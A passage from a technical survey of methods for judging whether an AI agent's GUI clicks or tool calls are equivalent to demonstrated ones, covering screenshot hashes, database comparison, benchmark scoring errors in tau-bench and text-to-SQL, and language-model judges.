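One mistake involved the three Delete links mentioned earlier. Each opens the same confirmation dialog, so the visible changes match and the probe treats the links as equivalent. But after confirmation, each link deletes a different label. Pressing the confirmation button as well and comparing the requests that follow could prevent this false acceptance.

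Running one more step before comparing the results can also help with typed text. If the person types "blue teapot" and the agent types "teapot blue", the search field contains different text after each action. Whether the difference matters depends on what the search returns, so the test would have to submit both queries.

The other mistake involved a search field that had focus after some page loads but not others, so reloading the page didn't fully restore its state. Clicking the field moved the focus in some runs and did nothing in others, which gave the same click two fingerprints. Setting the focus before each action would avoid the problem.

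A more serious failure occurred in the first Gitea run with the rewritten instructions. The probe's login had expired, and 52% of the clicks at box centres no longer produced the outcome recorded on the map. The researchers had already decided that this much drift would make a run invalid, so they discarded the run, logged in again and repeated the test, and the figure fell to 1.8%.

Carrying out the reference action twice might not have revealed this failure. If both attempts ran on the logged-out page, their fingerprints could match. The candidate action's fingerprint could match too, because clicking any empty part of a login page does nothing. The researchers noticed the problem because they compared the results of the reference clicks with those from an earlier run that had worked.

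### Other ways to record a result

A test could compare screenshots instead of the probe's list of outcomes. Two screenshots of the same page are rarely identical to the pixel, so programs often use a hash, a short code that stays the same when an image changes slightly. One common method shrinks the screenshot to 9 by 8 grey pixels and records whether each is brighter than the next. The test then counts the positions where the two codes differ.

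Shrinking the screenshot can erase small but important changes. If the screenshot is 1,280 by 720 pixels, each of the 72 grey pixels averages an area of about 142 by 90. A checkbox 16 pixels square covers 2% of that area, so ticking it will probably leave the code unchanged. But a large advert that changes on every visit can alter several positions in the code.

*UI-Oceanus* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used screenshot hashes to clean recorded actions before training agents on them. It discarded actions with no visible effect, including some that changed the DOM but not the screen. This was reasonable for cleaning training data, but an equivalence test that did the same would treat silently saving a draft as doing nothing.

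*UI-Oceanus* also compares accessibility trees. It turns each tree into a set of tokens that describe things like an element's type and its position, then measures how much two sets A and B overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

This measure, the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Suppose two results each have 200 tokens and differ only in whether a checkbox is ticked. They share 199 of 201 distinct tokens, so their similarity is 0.99. If they differ instead in an advert made of 20 tokens, they share 180 of 220, and the similarity is 0.82. If the threshold is low enough for results with different adverts to count as the same, results with different checkbox states will too. It is better to remove the advert's tokens and require the rest to be identical.

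The choice of tokens also affects which pages count as duplicates. Wu and colleagues wanted to remove repeated uses of the same page template, so their method ignores differences in content. It could therefore treat the pages for a blue teapot and a red one as duplicates, even though opening the wrong one is a mistake.

Descriptions of what a page is for have a similar weakness. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to group screens by their role in a task. Two pages that look quite different can both be for buying an item, and a route-setup page can look like the map of that route but have a different role.

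One evaluation compared functional groups with groups based on image hashes, using recorded actions from three phone apps and three websites. Each method's score was the similarity of action descriptions within the same transition between groups, minus the similarity across different transitions. The functional groups scored 24.2 points and the hash groups 9.75. The advantage varied a lot. On Google Maps the functional groups scored 21.9 and the hash groups −0.7, but on the car-sales site Carmax the hash groups did slightly better.

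This comparison also favours the functional groups, because the model that assigns a screen's role is given the action that follows, so it's less surprising that the groups predict actions well. An equivalence test also needs finer distinctions than *GUITAR* makes, since the blue and red teapot pages both have the role of buying an item.

Another approach describes the action instead of the page. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo et al., 2026) labels each action with a function and a consequence, using fixed vocabularies. Clicking a button that closes a dialog, for example, becomes "select button → close dialog box". These labels make it easier to see that clicking "Save" and pressing Ctrl+S do the same thing. A test would have to compare only the consequences, because the click's function is "select" and the shortcut's is "program".

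A language model assigned the consequences from the recorded trace, without seeing screenshots. Its consequence labels matched a person's on 87.3% of actions, and its labels for the element where the change occurred matched on 77.3%. Both labels can therefore match on at most 77.3% of actions, or about 67% if the errors are independent. Even perfect labels would miss some differences, since "Save" and "Discard" can both close a dialog box, and the three Delete links all open one.

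These labels were designed for studying how people and agents use computers, and they are better suited to that than to deciding whether two actions are equivalent. A test could use them to help find possible matches among actions recorded in different ways, then carry out those actions to check whether they have the same effect.

Comparing stored data avoids many of the problems with comparing screens. In *REAL*, a script compares a site's stored data before and after a task, and checks the changes against a list of expected values. An advert doesn't affect this comparison unless the site stores something about it, and the wrong teapot appears as a different product in the basket. An equivalence test would be safer if it compared all the changes made by each action, because an agent that adds the right teapot but also deletes the delivery address could pass a check that only covers expected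 values.

The comparison still has to ignore values such as order numbers and times, which differ even between identical orders. A larger problem is that many steps don't change any stored data. Opening a menu and clicking an empty part of the page both leave the database unchanged, so a test that compares only the database would accept one in place of the other. For individual steps, combining the probe's fingerprint, the values in any request, and the database difference where the test can let the request through is likely to work best.

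### Delayed and hidden effects

Every test has to stop waiting at some point, and the probe stops at most 1.75 seconds after the click. If a page takes three seconds to show its result, the probe may record "no effect". This causes a false rejection if the candidate action produces the same result before the probe stops. It causes a false acceptance if both actions are slow and their eventual results differ, because the probe records "no effect" for both.

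Waiting longer won't catch every effect, because a button may schedule an email for the next morning or start a subscription that renews in a month. Testers can inspect the queue of scheduled jobs or move the clock forward on a private copy of the software, but usually not on a live website.

Some effects are immediate but don't appear on the screen, such as changes to files, settings or background processes. Cui and colleagues gave a verifier agent tools to look for these. It first examines the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then earlier screenshots, and only then runs commands or operates the computer itself. This order saves time, but inspecting the computer can change its state. Opening a document, for instance, may update the list of recent files. A test should therefore inspect the results of both actions with the same commands in the same order, and restore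 the computer to the same starting state before each action.

### When the expected result is too narrow

Benchmarks such as OSWorld-Verified, the set of live desktop tasks, use a script to check the state at the end of a task against conditions written in advance. In principle the agent can take any route, but the script may still accept only one result.

Cui and colleagues checked these scripts on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no mistakes among the runs that the scripts passed. Among the runs that the scripts failed, one annotator found 37 that had succeeded and another found 35, with 34 in common. The scripts had passed about 202 of 361 tasks (55.9%). Adding the 34 raises the success rate to about 65%, so the scripts rejected roughly 14% of the successful runs.

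The examples show several kinds of mismatch between what the agent did and what the script accepted. When asked to change Chrome's language to Korean, the agent used shell commands instead of the browser's settings, and the script marked the attempt as a failure. When asked to rename a photo after the mountain in it, the agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". A third task asked for a new column in a table that already had columns A and B. The agent used column D, but the script checked only column C.

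Some of these rejections are correct under the same-result standard. Carrying out both actions and comparing the results would also have rejected the photo and the column, because a file with another name and a column in another place are different results, even if they satisfy the instruction. The annotators were judging whether the agent had completed the task, which is closer to the valid-step standard. The Chrome example depends on whether the commands changed the same setting as the menus would have.

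The scripts were also too strict with a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They passed 22.4% of its runs, or about 81, while the precision and recall that Cui and colleagues report for their verifier imply that people passed about 111. The scripts rejected around 27% of this agent's successful runs, nearly twice the share for Claude. They greatly understate how often each agent succeeds, but the gap between the two agents barely changes, from 33.5 points under the scripts to about 35 under human judgement.

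Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, found a similar problem on 165 web tasks. They reviewed the runs marked as failures for GPT-5.5 in four configurations and found that 9 to 14 in each had succeeded. Correcting these raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 points. Some runs had changed the website correctly in a way that the final check didn't detect. Others gave a correct answer in the wrong format, or reached the right result and then stopped in a way the checker couldn't handle. Because Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures, their corrections could only raise the scores. Cui and colleagues' check of the successes is stronger evidence that when these scripts are wrong, they are usually too strict.

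Testing each script on several correct solutions can reveal such errors before a benchmark is in use. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark for professional engineering software, requires a script to accept the reference solution and any valid alternatives, and to reject faulty work. People label the test solutions before the script runs, so its results can't influence the labels. After repairs, the scripts accepted all 96 reference solutions in a random sample, along with 85 alternatives that used a different simulation program or design. They also rejected all 21 empty submissions, which are easy to reject. A harder test would include near misses, such as a file saved under almost the right name or a correct value in the wrong column.

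## Comparing tool and API calls

Some agents skip the screen and call functions that the software offers through an application programming interface (API). To book a meeting, such an agent might make this call:

```
create_event(title="Budget review", start="2026-03-12T14:00",
             minutes=30, attendees=["ana", "ben"])
```

Calls are easier to compare than clicks because a call specifies the operation and its details, while a click's effect depends on what is on the page at those coordinates. The function's documentation usually lists the arguments, their types and their defaults. But an agent can still write the same request in several ways, or split it into several calls. Comparing the text of the calls takes the least work, and running both versions on copies of the software takes the most.

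### Exact match, and clicks recorded as calls

*GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records everything an agent does in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, including clicks, as a call. One step might be `click` with a position, and another might be `set_cell_value` with a cell and a number. API functions make up 19% of the steps, and the rest are mouse or keyboard actions. The demonstrations come from another agent, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

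A step succeeds if its function, arguments and status flag all match those of the demonstrated step. The status flag marks whether the agent continues or has finished. A click's position matches if it is inside the target's box, while arguments such as menu names and keystrokes must be identical.

Mu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this data. On PowerPoint tasks, with only screenshots as input, it matched the function on 91.0% of steps, the arguments on 56.7% and the status on 96.2%. All three matched on 56.5%, so the status flag made almost no difference. About 9% of steps had the wrong function, and another 34% had the right function with the wrong arguments.

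Many of the argument errors are clicks outside the target's box, so this test has the same faults as box rules. Like type checks, the function check also rejects some actions that have the same effect as the demonstrated one. If the demonstration puts 500 in a cell with `set_cell_value` and the agent clicks the cell and types 500, the workbook ends up the same, but the check rejects the agent's action.

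### Normalising the call

A test can avoid some false rejections by converting both calls to a standard form before comparing them. Suppose the agent books the meeting like this:

```
create_event(attendees=["ben", "ana"], title="Budget review",
             start="2026-03-12T14:00:00")
```

The arguments are in a different order, the start time includes seconds, and the duration is missing. If the function's default is 30 minutes, the call still books the same meeting. The test can establish this in four steps:

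1. Give every argument its name, and sort the arguments by name.
2. Fill in the defaults.
3. Convert each value to the type in the function's documentation, and each date to one format and time zone.
4. Sort any list whose order doesn't matter.

Each step needs some knowledge of the function. The order of guests doesn't matter, but the order of flights in a booking does. A default may depend on the state, for instance if users can set their own default meeting length. A missing argument can also have a different effect from an empty one. In an update, leaving out `attendees` normally keeps the guest list, while `attendees=[]` may remove everyone.

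As with typed dates, the test should convert only formats that the function accepts.

Reference calls need the same treatment. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page for a set of airline tasks described below, lists values of the wrong type among the errors in the original answers. If a reference answer has the text "2" where the function takes the number 2, an exact comparison rejects an agent's correct call.

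### Parsing the call and checking each argument

Models often write calls as lines of code. A parser can turn each call into a tree, with the function at the top and its arguments below, so that spacing and quotation marks no longer matter. The test then checks each part of the tree against the function's documentation and a list of permitted values. For the meeting, the permitted titles might include "Budget review meeting", and the permitted durations might be 30 or no value.

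*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* uses parse trees to evaluate single and parallel calls in several programming languages. The test doesn't have to run the functions, so it can cover thousands of them. According to EvalScope's documentation, the comparison covers parameter names, types and structures. EvalScope is an evaluation toolkit.

Checking arguments separately can let through a wrong combination. Suppose the meeting is at 14:00 in London, which is 15:00 in Paris. If an annotator permits both times and both time zones, the test will also accept 14:00 in Paris and 15:00 in London, each an hour off. The annotator should list the permitted pairs, or the test should convert all times to one zone before comparing them.

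The permitted values can also be incomplete, like any list of acceptable actions. Running the calls avoids this.

### Running both calls

For a function that only looks up or calculates something, the test can compare return values. *BFCL*, in the open-source evaluation collection Inspect Evals, gives the example reference call `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which calculates the probability of exactly 5 successes in 20 attempts when each succeeds 60% of the time. The test runs the agent's call and requires the same result.

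An agent could instead ask for the probability of 15 failures, with `n=20, k=15, p=0.4`. A parse-tree check would reject this call because two arguments differ. But exactly 5 successes in 20 attempts means exactly 15 failures, so both probabilities are about 0.00129. Rounding can still make the two results differ in the last digit, so an exact comparison might reject the call, but a comparison with a small tolerance would accept it.

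Return values are less informative for functions that change something. `create_event` may return only "OK", whatever the agent put in the calendar. For these functions, the test has to compare the databases afterwards. It still has to compare return values for lookups.

### One call in the demonstration, two from the agent

Suppose the demonstration books the meeting with the call at the start of this section, and the agent does it in two steps:

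```
create_event()                       # creates event 57, empty
update_event(id=57, title="Budget review",
             start="2026-03-12T14:00", minutes=30,
             attendees=["ana", "ben"])
```

The agent's first call has the right name but none of the arguments, and its second has all the details but the wrong name. Both fail every test that compares single calls.

Comparing whole sequences doesn't necessarily help. The `agentevals` package from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has four modes for comparing an agent's calls with a reference sequence. They require the same calls in the same order, the same calls in any order, at least the reference calls, or no calls beyond the reference ones. By default, a call matches a reference call only if it has the same arguments, so the agent's two calls fail in all four modes. A tester can loosen the argument check. If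 the check ignored arguments, the "at least" mode would accept the agent's sequence, but also a meeting on the wrong day.

The final records are much closer:

| Field | Demonstration | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 57 | 57 |
| Title | Budget review | Budget review |
| Start | 12 March, 14:00 | 12 March, 14:00 |
| Minutes | 30 | 30 |
| Guests | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Revision | 1 | 2 |
| Last changed | 09:00:01 | 09:00:04 |

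The records match if the test ignores the revision number and the time of the last change. IDs need more care, because the agent's meeting might be event 58 if the agent had first created and deleted a draft. The test can't drop the ID, since a room booking elsewhere in the database may refer to it. It should give matching events the same new ID wherever the old IDs appear, then compare.

The timing of the comparison also matters. A comparison made after the agent's first call fails because the calendar holds an empty event. One procedure is to save the database that the reference call produces, restore the starting state, and run the agent's calls one at a time. The test compares the databases after each change and accepts the sequence at the first match. It rejects the sequence if there is no match within, say, five calls.

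In a conversation, the end of each turn is a natural place to compare the effects of the agent's calls with those of the demonstrated calls. In September 2024, the Gorilla project added state checks for multi-turn tasks in V3 of its Berkeley leaderboard. According to EvalScope, these checks run at the end of every turn. V4 adds tasks such as web search and memory.

Checking every turn can catch mistakes that disappear by the end of the conversation. Suppose the user asks for a meeting at 14:00 and later asks to move it to 15:00. If the agent ignores the first request and creates a 15:00 meeting after the second, the final record is correct, but the meeting was missing from the calendar between the two requests.

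### What the final record hides

Suppose the agent's first call already invites Ana and Ben, but for 13:00, and its second call corrects the time. The final record matches the demonstration's, but if the calendar emails guests after each change, Ana and Ben receive two invitations instead of one, and the first has the wrong time.

To catch this, the test can run the calendar with a fake mail server and compare the messages as well as the records. Other effects outside the database, such as payments and text messages, need the same setup. Even a perfect comparison won't show every risk of working in two steps. If the connection fails after `create_event()`, the agent leaves an empty event in the calendar, while the demonstration's single call books either the whole meeting or nothing.

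Lookups don't change the database either. An agent that authorizes a refund without checking the policy may get the right answer by luck, and the database will look the same as if it had checked. If the order of the steps matters, the test has to check the calls as well as the result. LangChain recommends its strictest mode when an agent must look up a policy before authorizing an action.

Comparing databases can miss an action if the software fails to record it. Inspect Evals' *Tau2* describes a set of simulated banking tasks in which the original code had no table for reports of interest errors, so the call that files a report saved nothing. Inspect Evals added the table and considers the scoring unaffected, because the same code builds both the expected and the actual database. That is true when the agent files the report, but when it doesn't, the original code still produces matching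 databases, and the agent passes unless the task checks for the call separately.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a review that might have found this fault. The paper's benchmark of 1,000 tasks requires an exact match with the expected final database. Two annotators checked the database change made by every function, and the benchmark kept only the functions both considered correct.

### Wrong answers in tau-bench

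The banking tasks belong to the tau-bench family, the best-known use of database comparison for tool calls. In the original tau-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, an agent talks to a simulated customer and calls functions to change orders or flights. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The scorer compares the final database with an annotated goal state.

This only works if the annotated goal is right. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited every task and found many that were wrong. In one retail task, the expected answer exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, the expected answer gave a customer a $150 certificate that the policy didn't allow. An agent that followed the policy failed both. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92%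 on the retail tasks.

In 31 airline tasks and 53 retail tasks, the customer's request also left out something the agent needed to know. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the scorer accepted only one of them.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, clarified the instructions and ran three models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
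|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after the corrections. The gap between first and last was originally only six points, or three tasks, and it grew to 20 points. Clearer instructions also make a task easier, so the table doesn't show how much of the change came from fixing the scoring.

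Some corrections replaced a single sequence of calls with several acceptable ones. One customer wanted a different flight, a different passenger name and three bags, and the corrected task accepts these changes in any of three orders. If all three orders lead to the same database, comparing final states would already have counted them all as correct. Listing the orders matters only if the scorer compares calls, or if the database keeps a history of changes.

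Other corrections allow different results. In one case, a new booking can have either no bags or three free ones. Both bookings serve the customer, but they don't have the same effect because the final records differ.

As part of the audit, Cuadron and colleagues also counted the calls that change data and the calls that don't, and measured how far each count was from the reference. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each unit of difference in the number of data-changing calls cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for the other calls. This is partly because the scorer checks the database, which only data-changing calls can affect. The counts are also a poor substitute for comparing results. In the meeting example, the agent makes one change too many and still produces the right record.

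Princeton HAL simply removed 24 of the 50 airline tasks. This avoids arguments about how to correct them, but each of the 26 remaining tasks is worth almost four percentage points in a single run.

Sierra has since corrected the benchmark. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates version 1.0.0 of the current release, tau3-bench, to March 2026. EvalScope counts more than 75 task fixes, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* credits many of the corrections to outside audits, especially Amazon's, by Cuadron and colleagues. An airline or retail score needs a version number, because scores from 2024 and 2026 can be based on different expected answers.

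### Two queries that agree by chance

Even with a correct reference, two different calls can produce the same result by accident. The best measurements of this problem come from text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a SQL database query. Suppose the question asks for everyone aged 34 or over. The correct condition is `age >= 34`, but the model writes `age > 34`. If nobody in the test database is exactly 34, both queries return the same names.

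In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) call two queries equivalent only if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this for all queries, so they approximate this test by running both queries on a set of databases chosen to expose differences.

To choose the databases, the method makes small changes to the reference query, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, changing 34 to 35 or dropping a condition. This produces an average of 94 near misses per query. The method then generates random databases that include values close to those in the query, such as people aged 33, 34 and 35. It keeps a database only if the reference and a near miss return different results on it, and no database kept so far already separates those two queries. From 1,000 random databases, this leaves an average of 42 per query. The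 original single database failed to separate 5% of the near misses from the reference, while the 1,000 random ones failed on less than 1%.

Zhong and colleagues used these test suites to check 21 sets of model-generated answers to Spider, a collection of questions with reference queries. The table shows how often a wrong query passed when it was checked on only the original database.

| Difficulty | Average false acceptances | Worst of the 21 |
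|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Hard | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Extra hard | 11.0% | 17.6% |
| All | 6.5% | 9.0% |

These are percentages of all answers, including the correct ones. If a model gets 60% of the queries right and the single database wrongly accepts another 6.5%, the database has accepted about 16% of the wrong queries (6.5/40), and about one in ten of the queries it accepts is wrong (6.5/66.5).

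Comparing the structure of the queries led to the opposite error. Spider's official score breaks each query into clauses and checks whether the two sets match, much as a parse-tree test does for calls. Zhong and colleagues' adjusted version of this score wrongly rejected 2.6% of answers on average and 8.1% in the worst case, but wrongly accepted only 0.5%. Because of these rejections, one set of answers that was 61% correct lost 8 points and ranked below five less accurate sets.

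These rates depend on the test suites being correct. Zhong and colleagues checked 100 queries that the suites accepted and the structural score rejected, and judged all of them equivalent to the reference. But one of their examples is doubtful. It replaces `= "UAL"` with `LIKE "UAL"`, and in SQLite, the database software they used, `LIKE` ignores case by default, so the value "ual" would match only the `LIKE` condition.

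The suites also don't catch wrong values, because Zhong and colleagues followed Spider's rules and replaced the values in the model's query with those from the reference query before running it. A test of tool calls can't make this substitution, because the agent's mistakes are often in the values.

### Choosing more than one starting state

Different tool calls can also have the same effect by chance. Suppose the demonstration calls `cancel_events(day="Friday")` and the agent calls `cancel_events(organiser="ana")`. If Ana organized all of Friday's events and no others, both calls cancel the same events.

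Under the same-result standard, the two calls are equivalent in this state, so the test correctly accepts the agent's call. But the calls may have different effects on other calendars. If someone saves the agent's call as a weekly routine, or trains a model to make it whenever a user wants Friday free, it will cancel Ana's Thursday meetings as soon as she has some. A matching result from one starting state is therefore weak evidence that an agent understood the request, even when it is good evidence of what happened this time.

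The calls would give different results on a second calendar in which Ana also has a meeting on Thursday. Adding calendars at random may not help much, because a random calendar might have no meetings organized by Ana. A better way, suggested by Zhong and colleagues' method, is to change one argument of the reference call at a time and add starting states until each changed call gives a different result from the reference call.

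Choosing the states well can matter more than having many. When Zhong and colleagues replaced each full suite with one randomly generated database that included values close to those in the query, the verdicts on all 21 sets of answers stayed the same. They still recommend the full suite, since a single database can't distinguish every near miss from a correct query. Running the reference queries on one processor took 75 minutes with the full suites and 1.2 minutes with the original databases. Calls that change data would take longer, because the test has to restore each starting state between the two calls.

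The starting states also have to be possible. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a basketball database that records both the scores and the winner. A randomly generated database might list team A as the winner even though team B scored more. A query that checks the winner and one that compares the scores would then return different results, and the test would reject a query that works on any real data. The same error could occur in a calendar test that generated meetings that end before they start. Creating the starting states through the application's own functions avoids many such errors, because the application normally rejects impossible entries.

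## Asking a language model whether two actions are equivalent

Running both actions requires working software, and structural checks require the page's markup. Many recordings include only screenshots and a list of actions. A language-model judge can still judge these. It is a language or vision-language model that receives the evidence in a prompt and returns an answer such as "same" or "different". It is also cheap. Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-235B score an average of 4.7 candidate actions at each of 1,000 steps, and the calls cost $3.79, less than a tenth of a cent per action.

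### Three questions for a judge

Researchers put three different questions to these judges.

| Question | What it asks | Evidence the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Does the candidate action do what the reference action did? | The screen before, with both actions marked; the recorded next screen; the candidate's own next screen, if someone carried it out |
| Validity | Would the candidate action advance the task? | The task, the recent history, the current screen with the action marked, and the actions available to the agent |
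| Success | Did the whole run complete the task? | The task, the actions, the screens along the way, and the final state, including files and stored data where possible |

An action can be valid but not equivalent to the demonstrated one, like correcting a typo that the person left in, or equivalent but not valid, like repeating a mistake in the recording. A run can also succeed even if the agent clicked a wrong link and had to go back.

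The prompt should contain only the information the model needs to answer the question. If the model is judging whether an action is valid, showing it the reference action may lead it to mark down good actions that differ from the reference. Including the task in a prompt about equivalence may lead the model to accept an action because it helps with the task, even though its effect differs from the reference action's.

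A prompt can also ask about equivalence but define it narrowly. *UI-Oceanus* (Wu et al.) asks a judge whether a predicted action is "visually and functionally consistent" with the recorded one, given one screenshot and a description of each action. The criteria amount to the same-target standard, since they require the same visual element and a consistent action type. Pressing Enter therefore fails if the person clicked the magnifier icon, even if both have the same effect. The criteria also accept synonyms, such as "Submit" for "Confirm". This is sensible when a model describes its actions in words, but it could let through a click on the wrong button if the page has both. The score is 0 or 1, with no option for cases the screenshot doesn't settle.

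### A prompt with an "uncertain" option

Here is a short prompt for the equivalence question:

```
Two actions, A and B, start from the same screen.
Decide whether they have the same effect.

Evidence:
- the screen before, with A circled in blue and B in orange
- the screen after A
- the screen after B, if available

First list what A changed. Then list what B changed, or what
on the screen shows what B would change. Then answer:

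SAME       the evidence shows the same effect
DIFFERENT  the evidence shows different effects
UNCERTAIN  the evidence does not settle it

Similar labels or icons are not enough for SAME.
Ignore clocks, adverts and the mouse pointer.
```

Suppose a calendar shows a window for editing the meeting "Budget review". Someone has just changed the time from 14:00 to 15:00. In the recording, the person clicks "Save". The agent clicks the X in the corner of the window.

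Given only the screen before the click, the judge should answer UNCERTAIN, because some calendars save each change as the user makes it, while others discard unsaved changes when the user clicks the X. Adding the recorded next screen doesn't help much. It shows the meeting at 15:00, which establishes what "Save" did but not what the X would do. A careless judge might answer SAME because both clicks close the window.

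The screen after the candidate action can show whether the visible results match. If the meeting is at 14:00, the answer is DIFFERENT, provided the judge detects that one small block is an hour higher. If the meeting is at 15:00, the visible results match. But "Save" may also email the new time to the guests, and the X may not. If emails count as part of the result, a screenshot of the calendar isn't enough, and the answer is still UNCERTAIN.

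The scorer then needs a rule for uncertain pairs, as it does for UNKNOWN results from the structural checks. It can carry out the candidate action, ask a person, or leave the step out of the score.

Swapping the two actions and asking again is an easy extra check. If A has the same effect as B, then B has the same effect as A, so the order shouldn't change the verdict. If it does, the pair belongs with the uncertain ones.

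### How judges perform on single actions

Few studies seem to compare a language model's equivalence judgments with people's. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues come fairly close by checking their consequence labels, but two actions with the same label can still have different effects. Most of the other evidence concerns validity, or whether an element fits an instruction.

In *CONCLICK*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that turn an instruction into a click. To find out how many of the apparent errors were valid alternatives, they took 500 cases in which a model had clicked an element other than the annotated one. They drew a green box around the annotated element and a red box around the model's choice, then asked Gemini 3.5 Flash whether the instruction fitted the green box, the red box, both or neither. It chose "only green" in 94% of cases, so by its judgments at most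 6% of the clicks were valid alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues carried out the clicks and found that between 14% and 38% of the rejected ones had the right result. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the software. Their two web applications are full of duplicate links, while several of the datasets in *CONCLICK* consist largely or entirely of desktop screens, where duplicates are less common. The method may also contribute, because Gemini couldn't see where a link led and the annotated element was always marked in green, a colour that people and presumably models associate with a right answer. Assigning the colours at random would remove that hint. Two people checked 100 clicks by hand, but only to confirm that the clicks had missed the target, so their check didn't test Gemini's verdicts.

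Zhang and colleagues used a more careful prompt to choose training examples. They told Gemini not to reject the red element merely because it differs from the annotation, and added an option for insufficient evidence. They kept a pair only if Gemini judged the green element right and the red one wrong. This discards every doubtful case, which matters little when there are plenty of examples.

*FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory for web agents, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether an action is valid without showing it a reference action. The model receives the task, the recent history, the current screenshot, the list of available action types and one candidate action. To pass, the action must be well formed, target something visible, fit the state of the page and be a reasonable step towards the goal. It fails if it repeats something that has already had no effect,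 or declares the task finished when the screen doesn't support that. The prompt also states that more than one action can be valid.

It also instructs the judge to answer "invalid" when uncertain, so a correct click on an unlabelled icon may be marked invalid if the screenshot doesn't make the icon's purpose clear. Zhang and colleagues used this judge on 100 decisions to compare two ways of reading from memory. When they replaced a short, relevant extract with an entire earlier run, the share of valid actions fell by 22 to 25 points with one method and by 6 to 12 with the other. A gap that large could remain despite a fair number of mistaken verdicts if the mistakes affected both methods equally. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may be biased, since all their scores rely on the same model.

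In a harder test of the validity question, Im and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review each action it proposed before taking it, a technique called self-reflection. If the review found a problem, the agent received the criticism and could change its action. Only 52.94% of the flagged actions were wrong according to MobiBench's lists of acceptable actions. The agent corrected 80 wrong actions but replaced 127 right ones with wrong ones, and its task success fell from 42.72% to 38.19%.

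The published figures give a rough estimate of the reviewer's errors. Im and colleagues put the 80 corrections at 44% of the true errors. If "true errors" means the errors that the reviewer flagged, it flagged about 340 actions, of which 180 were wrong and 160 right. Before the review, GPT-4.1 got 81.06% of the benchmark's 4,173 steps right.

| | Right actions | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 180 |
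| Not flagged | 3,220 | 610 |
| Share flagged | 5% | 23% |

The reviewer flagged only 5% of the correct actions as wrong, but nearly half its flags were still mistaken because correct actions outnumbered wrong ones by more than four to one. It also missed about three-quarters of the errors. A benchmark scored with these verdicts would have reported that about 92% of the actions were correct, instead of 81%.

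One likely reason is that the reviewer and the agent were the same model, so whatever misled the agent could also mislead the reviewer. Im and colleagues suggest that a stronger reviewer or a more elaborate procedure might do better. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) offers some support. It trains models specifically to score the steps of web agents against a checklist for the task. Feedback from the smaller model raised an agent's success rate by 3.0 points, and feedback from the larger one by 4.2 points, to 27.9%. The agents and tasks differ from those in MobiBench, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

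### How judges perform on whole runs

Much better measurements exist for the success question. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the runs, and when two people labelled the same run, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time. The paper then tested 12 judges for precision (the share of accepted runs that had succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that the judge accepted).

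| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with the final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with the final accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge that reads summaries of each change | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The rules instead rejected 44% of the successful runs. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence was marked as failed because the rule required the exact text "Acadia National Park".

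Both kinds of error can change a ranking. On the WebArena tasks, the experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's. The GPT-4o judge reversed that order, passing 50.0% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 52.6% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's. The rules also reversed it, passing 25.6% and 29.5% respectively.

Those models are now old, but a newer comparison shows that hard cases are still a problem. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) compares three existing judges with a new one, also called VeriCUA, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. TRM assesses a run in a single call, CUAJudge checks a list of key points, and OS-Themis checks milestones in order. VeriCUA writes a list of requirements, then chooses which screens or data to inspect for each. The paper tests all four judges on OSReward, a set of runs labelled by people, and on its hard subset.

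| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 82.2% | 57.4% | 24.8 points |
| CUAJudge | 83.7% | 63.4% | 20.3 points |
| OS-Themis | 80.2% | 65.7% | 14.5 points |
| VeriCUA | 87.2% | 70.4% | 16.8 points |

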